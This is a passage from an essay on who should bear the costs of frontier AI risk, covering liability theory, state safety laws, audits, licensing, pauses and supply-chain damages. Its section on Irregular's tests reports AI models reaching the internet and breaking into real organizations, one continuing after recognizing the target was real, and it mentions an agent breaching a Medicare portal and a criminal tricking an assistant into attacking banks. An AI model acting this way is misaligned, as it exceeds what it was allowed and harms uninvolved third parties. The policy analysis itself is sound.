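On Bazargan's formula, the developer couldn't be made to pay $8 billion to prevent $5 billion of expected harm. If its responsibility is 0.2, as in the hospital example, it is liable to bear at most 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion, which wouldn't cover the measure even at $2 billion. A careful company would take a precaution so clearly worth its cost, so the developer must still pay the $2 billion, but it has no such duty to pay $8 billion.

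Karhu's example of the bank charge showed that someone can owe more than the victim receives, but the payer in that example was at fault, and the excess was a tenth. Here the developer has done nothing wrong, and the measure costs 60 per cent more than the harm it prevents.

But responsibility for a threat may not be the only ground of liability. Tadros argues in *Duty and Liability* that a person is liable to bear a cost for some purpose whenever she has an enforceable duty to bear it. Suppose you can save a drowning child but would lose a finger. Tadros thinks you must save her, and that if you refuse, someone else may throw you into the pond so that the child can climb out. He thinks they may do this even if you are unconscious beside the pond and never had a chance to refuse. On his view, you have no right to keep the finger if the child would die as a result, even though you didn't put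 her in danger or forfeit anything.

Tadros adds that contributing to a danger can strengthen the duty, even if the person isn't responsible for the danger. In his example, a man has given money to a charity for twenty years without any reason to suspect that it is a front for criminals, who are now planning to kill people. Tadros thinks he must do more to stop them than someone who never gave. If he had instead worked for the charity and drawn a salary, his duty might be even stronger because he would also have benefited, but he still wouldn't have to give up his life.

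A frontier developer contributes to the danger, profits from it and, unlike the donor, knows that its work is risky. So it should do more than a stranger would have to, but how much more is unclear. Tadros stipulates that the rescuer must give up a finger but not a foot, and admits he isn't sure where the limit lies. Rescue cases also involve a small sacrifice for a much greater good, whereas spending $8 billion to prevent $5 billion of harm costs more than it saves.

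Saving 500 lives a year may be a much greater good than $8 billion is to a company that can afford it, but this is Keating's argument again, since it depends on not exchanging lives for dollars at the usual rate. Tadros helps to explain why the state may enforce such a duty, and why it needn't wait for the company to refuse, but he doesn't show that the duty exists.

Risk aversion might also justify buying the measure at $8 billion. People who insure their houses pay more than their expected loss because they would rather accept a small certain cost than a small chance of ruin. The public might feel the same about losing a million people. That would be a good reason for society to want the measure, but if the developer has already done everything due care requires, it would also be a reason for the public to contribute to the cost.

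If frontier development is impermissible even with due care, a developer that continues could hardly refuse any life-saving precaution as too burdensome.

### Rules that need no liability argument

Tadros's account also applies to regulation. High earners are liable to a just tax whether or not they could have foreseen earning so much. Similarly, a legislature can make companies fill in forms or submit to inspections without showing that any of them is responsible for a threat, as long as the requirement serves a public purpose and the burden is proportionate to it. A liability argument becomes useful when the burden is heavy enough that a company could reasonably ask why the public doesn't bear it instead.

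The public purpose of regulation here is to reduce catastrophic risk. Negligence law relies on the prospect of damages to make people careful, but Keating argues in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that its idea of reasonable care doesn't reflect clearly enough the need for greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against injuries that fully heal. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* presents direct regulation as the remedy for this gap.

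### Disclosure

Three American states now have frontier AI safety laws. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

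Under SB 315, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)).

These duties take staff time and may expose some commercial secrets. They let other people act sooner, though they don't directly make a model safer. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach 29 days before the company told the Australian agency. A 72-hour rule that covered such breaches would have cut the delay to three days. The Illinois rule might not cover a breach with so little effect. Its reports would also go to Illinois officials, so victims elsewhere would still depend on someone passing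 on the warning.

A state hardly needs a theory of liability to ask for this much. Responsibility is more useful in explaining who should pay the regulator's costs. Illinois makes large developers pay proportional fees to cover the cost of running the law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. These companies should pay rather than taxpayers because the state needs the office only as a result of what they do, and they can easily afford the fees.

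### Independent audits

The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring an outside audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company does what the law and its own published framework require. The company has to pay the auditor, its engineers have to spend time answering questions, and confidential information might leak.

An audit's effect depends on what the auditor finds and on whether anyone then has to act. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, gives an example from the 1980s. American Airlines supplied other airlines with a flight-booking program, and an audit revealed that the program always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president told Congress that this preference was the whole point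 of building the system. The audit hadn't shamed him into stopping, but it gave the government the evidence to write rules against the practice.

An auditor who sees only what customers see will learn much less. According to the same analysis, companies keep the workings of most AI systems as trade secrets, so outsiders struggle to test them. An auditor who checks only paperwork could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without learning that the tests were poor.

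Requiring frontier AI developers to have their safety claims audited seems to fall within a state's ordinary authority. Governments make large companies have their accounts audited without accusing them of fraud, and investors couldn't trust the accounts otherwise. The public has a similar reason to want safety claims checked, and it has more at stake than investors do.

The penalties in Illinois are weak for companies of this size. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5 million. A developer that skipped it and paid the maximum fine for one violation would save $4 million the first time and $2 million each time after that, unless the attorney general counted several violations. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties,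 and private citizens have no right to sue under the law.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois. Only developers that break a rule pay these fines, so a large fine is much easier to justify than a large charge on every careful company.

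California has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes SB 813 as a voluntary and flexible framework. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to operate in California.

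Under SB 813, a developer may pay its auditor at the market rate but may not make the payment depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. A state could address this by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

### Trading audits for protection from lawsuits

Some people want to reward companies for accepting audits by protecting them from lawsuits. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a tracking site's summary of an earlier version of the bill, suggests that developers sued over a certified model could have had a legal presumption in their favour. The law California passed doesn't do this. If someone claims that a model caused harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

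Developers need some reward for agreeing to a voluntary audit, and one might accept much closer scrutiny if it no longer had to fear an unpredictable jury. Whether this trade is fair depends on what victims could otherwise have claimed. Under negligence law, a careful developer would usually win anyway. A presumption that audited companies took due care would spare it some legal costs, but it would also protect a careless company that happened to pass.

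Under strict liability, the trade would cost victims far more. Suppose the developer whose model shut down the hospitals had passed a $5 million audit, and the law therefore barred the hospitals' claim. The developer would have avoided a $50 million debt by spending $5 million, and the hospitals would have borne the loss without agreeing to it. The audit may have made the accident less likely, but that doesn't compensate the people it harmed. An audit is evidence of whether the developer released the model carefully, and under strict liability a careful developer can still owe compensation.

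A fairer trade would give victims another way to get compensation, as New Zealand's accident scheme does. A legislature could offer audited developers protection from punitive damages or a lower insurance premium, while keeping their duty to compensate victims. It could also exempt them from lawsuits entirely if they had already paid enough into a fund for victims. Without such an arrangement, California's final rule is better than the earlier proposal, because a court can give a good audit the weight it deserves and ignore a superficial one.

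### Outside evaluators and licences

Evaluators test the model itself, whereas an auditor might examine only the company's procedures. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments should develop such testing gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the testing to be compulsory, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain level of computing power for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

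Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require a developer to accept review by an evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would receive the full version of the developer's latest risk report and access to its most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. The evaluator couldn't reveal confidential details such as a model's design, but the developer couldn't otherwise stop it from publishing criticism.

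These are larger burdens than filling in a report, since they expose a company's most valuable secrets to outsiders and may delay a release. When a developer proposes a rule that would bind itself, that is decent evidence that it could bear the burden, but weaker evidence that other companies could. A rich company may also like a rule that its poorer rivals can't afford, so a legislature shouldn't take its word for how heavy the burden should be.

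A licensing system would let a regulator stop a release, whereas an evaluator can only warn people. Amodei compares licensing with how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He thinks the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards.

The main cost of a licence is often delay. Suppose a review takes three months, and each month costs the developer $1 billion in profit and its customers $1 billion in benefits. The review then costs $6 billion, even if the testing itself is free. If it would halve the 0.1 per cent risk for a year, it prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it fails the cost-benefit test. A two-month review would cost $4 billion and pass. On Keating's view, the three-month review might also be justified, unless the delay held back something that would have saved lives.

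A licensing scheme must also settle who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that a model is too dangerous, an honest regulator will approve many releases because nobody can measure the risk, while if the developer must show that the model is safe enough, the same uncertainty will block those releases. It is fairer to make the developer produce the evidence than to make the public prove that it is in danger, because the developer chose to create the risk and knows most about it.

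Governments license pilots and doctors without treating them as threats, so the ordinary authority of the state can justify a licensing system. Refusing a licence imposes a much heavier burden than requiring one, because it can destroy the value of years of work. A developer that expected compensation for a refusal would need to show that it was entitled to release the model. It had no such entitlement if the refusal rests on good evidence of danger, but it has a much stronger claim if the regulator was merely slow or careless.

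### Pauses

A pause leaves staff and computers idle and may let a rival catch up. Frontier developers paused some of their own work in 2026, which suggests that they can bear at least a short interruption. But they chose when to stop and for how long, so their example is weak evidence of whether they could bear a long pause on a regulator's timetable. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a careful company can't count on it to hold back a less careful rival.

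Two kinds of compulsory pause need different justifications. If one developer's agents keep escaping from their test environments, a regulator could order that developer to stop until it fixes the problem. This is about as close as regulation comes to defensive liability, because the company is responsible for a particular danger and stopping its work would reduce that danger. The public wouldn't owe the developer compensation for its lost time, just as the pedestrian could wreck the driver's car to save her leg without owing him compensation.

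An industry-wide pause also stops companies whose tests are secure. These companies may be responsible for some risk, but not for the escapes, so the regulator needs evidence that the danger is common to the whole industry. If it has that evidence, one advantage of a general pause for the companies is that none of those it covers falls behind another, though each loses time. The public loses more than it would if only one company were stopped, because it has to wait for every company's new models.

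### Innovation, competition and small developers

People have long objected to burdens on dangerous technology on the ground that everyone benefits from progress. In *Losee v. Buchanan*, an American case from 1873, a mill's steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's buildings. The court refused to make the mill owner, who had been careful, pay for the damage. It said that "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads", and that the neighbour was compensated by his share of the general good.

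Keating thinks the court made the wrong comparison. It asked whether industry had left the neighbour better off than he would have been without it, when it should have asked whether some other way of sharing industry's burdens would have given anyone less reason to complain. If boiler owners had been required to pay for the damage, society would still have had steam boilers, and the neighbour would have had his buildings repaired. Similarly, a developer can't defend skipping a safety test by pointing out that AI makes people richer than their grandparents, if people could have had nearly all of that gain with the test.

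The objection to regulation is partly right, because rules do stop or delay some useful products, and people who would have benefited seldom know what they missed. That loss should count in full when the product would have saved lives. It is a good argument against a slow licensing office, but not against requiring an incident report within three days.

The objection from competition is that careful companies will lose customers to careless ones. Suppose the developer adopts the measure that halves its risk, raises its prices to pay for it, and loses some customers to a rival. If the extra business raises the rival's yearly chance of causing the same disaster by 0.02 percentage points, the public's expected loss rises by $2 billion. The measure then saves $3 billion rather than $5 billion, so it is still worth its $2 billion cost, but only narrowly. A rule that binds both companies avoids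 this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer regulation to voluntary care.

The feasibility standard makes some allowance for rivals abroad, but it doesn't remove the problem they pose. According to Waisman (2016), the standard requires more care only up to the point where it would threaten the existence or competitive stability of the regulated industry. So if strict rules in one country merely moved frontier development to another, the standard would require less. To invoke this limit, a company would have to show that the rule threatened the industry and not just its own profits. The existence of a foreign competitor wouldn't be enough.

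Companies also complain about having to satisfy several states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions and requirements of the three laws nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. The Illinois law also stops cities and counties from adding their own rules. Filing similar reports in three states is little more than a nuisance for companies this large, and a federal law could eliminate it.

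Small developers have a stronger complaint, because an audit costs about the same for any developer. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 million in annual revenue a tenth of that revenue. But the complaint mostly doesn't apply to laws passed so far, because Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The same audit would cost them less than 1 per cent of that revenue.

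However, revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. As training becomes cheaper, a company with few customers might build a model as dangerous as a rich company's, and the harm to its victims would be no smaller. It is reasonable to excuse small companies from expensive checks that add a little safety, or to have the public pay for those checks. But a company must not train a dangerous model if it can't afford the minimum of care, just as a person must not keep a tiger without a secure cage.

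## Dividing the burden among developers, users, investors and the public

In most of the examples so far, a single company has had to pay for the damage. Usually, though, several parties are involved by the time a model causes harm. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software business, which builds it into an assistant for people who run websites. A criminal signs up, tricks the assistant into helping him attack a group of banks, and does $900 million of damage. The banks use neither company's products. The police catch the criminal, but he has no money left. Both companies took due care, but the law makes them strictly liable.

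The criminal's guilt doesn't reduce the companies' responsibility. Planning a burglary with a partner doesn't halve a burglar's guilt, and Bazargan likewise measures each person's responsibility separately. But the banks may not collect more than they lost, so someone has to divide $900 million among people whose responsibility doesn't add up to any fixed total.

### Four ways to divide $900 million

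Dividing by causal contribution works well when each party adds a separate amount of harm. If one factory dumps 60 barrels of waste in a field and another dumps 40, they can split the cleanup bill 60 to 40. But in the attack on the banks, removing any one of the model, the assistant or the criminal would have prevented the whole loss, so each party made a difference of $900 million. Their contributions add up to $2.7 billion, three times the damage. Since this test gives no reason to charge one party more than another, the natural result is $300 million each.

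Suppose the developer made $60 million from supplying the business, the business made $30 million from the assistant, and the criminal stole $10 million, which he has spent. If we divide the burden in proportion to benefit, they would owe $540 million, $270 million and $90 million respectively. Two to one seems a sensible ratio between the companies, but it is absurd that the criminal owes the least. If he had wrecked the computers but failed to steal anything, he would owe nothing.

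If whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply must pay for it, the criminal owes everything, since he only had to leave the banks alone, and the banks recover nothing. If the rule excludes him, the business owes all $900 million, because it could have prevented the attack with $5 million of identity checks, while the developer would have needed $20 million of extra monitoring. The business would owe this even though neither company was careless. An attack like this had a one in a thousand chance of happening, so its expected cost was only $900,000, less than either precaution would have cost.

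That is hard on the business if it didn't know what the developer knew. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that others earlier in the supply chain have found. If the developer knew that its model could be tricked this way and didn't disclose it, the business had no real chance to avoid the harm cheaply.

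Finally, suppose the developer has $8 billion and the business has $1 billion. If each pays the same fraction of its wealth, the developer owes $800 million and the business owes $100 million.

| Rule | Developer | Business | Criminal | What the banks collect if each party pays only its own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | $600 million |
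| Benefit | $540 million | $270 million | $90 million | $810 million |
| Cheapest avoidance | $0 | $0 | $900 million | $0 |
| Ability to pay | $800 million | $100 million | $0 | $900 million |

Only dividing the burden by ability to pay would compensate the banks in full, but ability to pay doesn't determine who should pay, because plenty of rich companies had nothing to do with the attack. Neither does causation, because the attack also required computer chips and electricity, and nobody thinks the power company owes $180 million.

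*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. This is partly because companies could escape liability based on culpability by pointing out that the AI agent had acted on its own. The proposal is sensible, but the two tests are better suited to different purposes. A party should share the burden only if it knowingly ran a risk of this kind and could reasonably have avoided it, which includes both companies and excludes the power company. What each company knew and could have done is then a good guide to its share. Wealth matters most when another party that shares the burden can't pay.

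### Who carries the criminal's share

Under *proportional liability*, each party pays its own share and no more. Under *joint liability*, the banks may collect the whole sum from any one party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Taking equal shares of $300 million:

- Under proportional liability, the banks collect $600 million and bear the criminal's $300 million themselves.
- Under joint liability, the banks might collect $900 million from the developer. The developer recovers $300 million from the business and nothing from the criminal, so it ends up paying $600 million.
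- If the law instead splits the missing share between the parties that can pay, each company pays $450 million.

A developer could fairly ask why it should pay for someone else's crime. The best answer relies on Burri's second limit, that a risk-imposer is responsible only for harm from the dangers its duties of care exist to control. For a developer's safeguards, criminal misuse is one of the main ones, so the developer can't treat it as unforeseeable. The banks did nothing to create the danger, so it is fairer that the companies bear the missing share than that the banks do. It is also fairer to split that share between the companies than to leave it with whichever one the banks happened to sue.

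Joint liability also helps victims who can't see what happened inside the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how companies can see little of the chain beyond the firms they have contracts with, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon." The banks don't even have such contracts. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes how hard it is to prove each party's causal share when different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. It recommends something like Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which it describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless that contributor can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on companies that have the records.

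Proportional liability would reward a company for dividing responsibility among more parties. Suppose the developer moves its safety monitoring to a subsidiary with no assets. Liability is then split into four equal shares of $225 million, and the banks can collect only $450 million. *Governing AI Agents* cites a suggestion by Cobbe and colleagues that companies may deliberately spread responsibility along a supply chain.

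The drawback of joint liability is that a rich company can end up paying the shares of everyone it deals with. A developer might then refuse to supply small businesses or demand that they carry insurance they can't afford. This is a reason to let a party with a very minor role pay only its own share, but the developer's role in this case isn't minor.

The law is clearer about who can be held liable than about how much each party should bear. The European Union's product liability rules let a victim recover full compensation from any liable company, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that they also cover manufacturers of defective components. According to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), India's consumer protection law seems to cover everyone in the supply chain but doesn't explain how to divide liability among them.

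### "A rival would have built it anyway"

Suppose the developer proves that if it had never trained its model, a rival would have released an equally dangerous one, and the criminal would have done the same damage with that. The developer then seems to have made no difference to the banks, so why should it pay?

If the developer may make this excuse, the rival could have made it too had it released its model first. Each company's contribution would then be zero, and nobody would owe anything for a loss that the two companies could have prevented by both holding back. Under the same test, contributions came to $2.7 billion when three parties were each necessary, but they come to zero here because neither company was necessary. The test is a poor measure of responsibility in both cases. Each company's excuse is also true partly because the other was willing to build the model.

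The reply also omits the claim the banks would have had against the rival if the rival's model had caused their $900 million loss. They now have no such claim. So even if the developer only took the rival's place in causing the loss, it must also owe what the rival would have owed, or its conduct leaves the banks worse off. The argument is weaker if the rival was insolvent, since the claim would have been worth little. But it would be strange for a developer's debts to depend on the solvency of a company that harmed nobody.

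If a developer denies responsibility for damage on the grounds that a rival would have built the same model anyway, it can't take credit for the model's benefits, such as medical discoveries, since the rival's model would also have produced them.

The reply that a rival would build the model anyway is stronger when the burden is meant to prevent harm. If a regulator orders one developer to stop and a rival finishes the same model three months later, the order has delayed the model by three months at most. That may not justify a very costly pause, although it is also a reason to stop both companies. A developer that really is more careful than its rival might even reduce the danger by winning the rival's customers, if its entry doesn't make the rival hurry. It would still owe as much after an accident, because the purpose of payment is to repair the loss. If frontier development is impermissible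 even with due care, the reply also fails as a defence of going ahead, since another company's readiness to do wrong doesn't make it right.

### The breaches during Irregular's tests

In 2026 several companies publicly disagreed about who was responsible for a series of real breaches. Irregular, a security company, runs tests in which an AI model tries to break into the computers of an invented firm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet during such tests and broken into three real organizations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

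In one case, the invented firm shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows. It continued even after recognizing that the target was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

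Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Its instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when they did have access. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have checked the connections and logs more carefully, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits Anthropic to fixing its testing but not to paying the victims.

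Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which replied that it was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. In September, Google said that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports Google's statement that the model had stopped itself each time and that no public announcement was needed because its safety checks had worked.

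Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, admits that its staff missed the clash of names and left internet access on by mistake. But it adds that the models targeted the real website "despite receiving no such instructions", and that the site lacked several common security practices. Irregular therefore spreads the responsibility across itself, the models and one of the victims. It also reports that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations involved attacks on outside targets, which helps to explain why nobody noticed them.

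Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the affair largely as a failure to manage a supplier. That is a fair description of the open internet connection, which Irregular could easily have closed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. But the laboratories had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards for these tests, and Anthropic concedes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Having removed those safeguards, the laboratories had more reason to check that the models could not reach the internet.

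This argument shouldn't matter much to the organizations that the models broke into. The courts made Rylands pay for the flood from his reservoir although it was his contractors who were careless, and a laboratory that hires a tester is in a similar position. Under joint liability, a victim could claim all its losses from the laboratory, which could then recover Irregular's share under their contract. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies a developer as the deployer when the harm comes from its own pre-release test. That is only a rule for sorting incidents, but it fits here because the test was for the developer's benefit.

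Irregular's point about the victim's security is slightly stronger than the same point would be from OpenAI about Hugging Face, because weak passwords are easier to fix than unknown software flaws. But the victim's share of the burden, if any, should be small, since it had no reason to expect an AI company's test. The Cloud Security Alliance compares such breaches to a chemical plant accident whose fumes drift over people "who never signed a contract with the plant".

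Even if laboratories had to pay for accidents in safety tests, they would still have good reason to test, and to do so securely, because they would face much larger bills under strict liability if they released an untested model.

It isn't known whether the victims will seek compensation. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer when asked whether any affected organizations were considering legal action against them. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

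### When the developer can't take the model back

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it without asking. If the model in the bank attack had been one of these, the developer might never have known who the criminal was, and it couldn't have watched him, closed his account or repaired the fault in copies it didn't control.

The rules for dividing the bill disagree even more when a developer gives its model away. The developer earns little from each user, so it owes little under the benefit rule. But it could prevent misuse only before release because it chose to give up every later opportunity. The other parties are also more likely to have no money. If the business in the example were a hobbyist with no assets, the banks would collect $300 million under proportional liability and $900 million under joint liability, all from the developer.

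*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes reducing a developer's liability, and increasing the deployer's or user's, when somebody downstream strips the safeguards from a model hosted on the developer's own servers. European law similarly treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider. Shifting responsibility this way seems right when a firm removes safeguards that nobody expected it to be able to remove. It seems wrong for published weights if the developer knew that people could and would remove the safeguards. Whoever removes them becomes more responsible, but a developer that released the model anyway doesn't become much less so.

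There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model, and small firms can use it without depending on a few large companies. Withholding a new model may also prevent very little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. A developer that gains almost nothing from a widely useful release has a better claim to public help with its liability than one that sells access.

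But a developer with only one chance to catch a danger should take more care over it. American policy was moving in the opposite direction in August 2026. Pardesi and Dey report that the Trump administration told companies that month that its planned voluntary safety tests wouldn't cover open-weight models.

### Who pays when a company pays

A developer that owes $300 million in damages and has 30 million subscribers could cover the bill by charging each of them an extra $10. But if its rivals owe nothing, customers will leave for a cheaper service, so most of the damages will come out of profits. If every developer has to pay a similar insurance premium, they can all raise their prices, and customers will bear more of the cost.

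It is usually fair for customers to pay something toward the cost of the accidents a service causes. If the price leaves that cost out, other people subsidize them. A higher price also leads people who hardly value the service to give it up, which reduces the risk. A higher price is harder on someone who can't easily do without the service, such as a patient who relies on an AI translator to talk to a doctor. But it is better to help that patient with the price than to keep the service cheap for everyone, which would leave the banks to pay for the accidents.

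Shareholders also have little to complain about, because they would have kept the profits if nothing had gone wrong, and they can limit their losses by investing in many companies. But investors who sold before the attack keep their gains, while those who bought after the release pay for a decision they had no say in. An annual premium is fairer in this respect, because it charges whoever owns the company while the risk lasts.

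Employees are the most sympathetic of the three groups. Most of them didn't decide to release the model, and they can't spread their careers across many employers as investors can spread their savings across many companies. Still, if a business can afford its wages only by leaving strangers to bear the cost of its accidents, those strangers are paying part of the wages. The company can protect its junior staff by cutting dividends and executive pay before it cuts jobs.

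### What the public should contribute

The public can benefit from frontier AI even without using it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This doesn't weaken the state's safety claims against OpenAI, but it makes it harder to say that only the companies profited from the risk.

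Suppose the state collected $25 million in tax on the $90 million that the developer and the business made between them. Under the benefit rule, leaving aside the criminal's takings, the state would owe 25/90 × $900 million = $250 million, and the companies would owe the other $650 million. That is probably too much for the state to owe, because it didn't choose to release the model and it spends its tax revenue on schools and hospitals for people who gained nothing else from AI. Paying taxes also shouldn't reduce what a company owes the banks.

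Public money is easier to justify once the companies have paid what they can, or when nobody can work out who owes what. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that roughly 60 per cent of awards from America's vaccine injury fund come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay victims quickly while companies argued about their shares. Developers should supply most of the money through a levy, because otherwise the fund would relieve them of the cost of risks they chose to run.

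It also matters which public contributes. Australian taxpayers paid for the clean-up after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but California collects more of the tax from OpenAI's success. If each country compensated only its own victims, the places that gain least from frontier AI could pay for much of its damage. A fund that covers victims abroad would be fairer, with the governments that collect the most tax from the industry making the largest public contributions.
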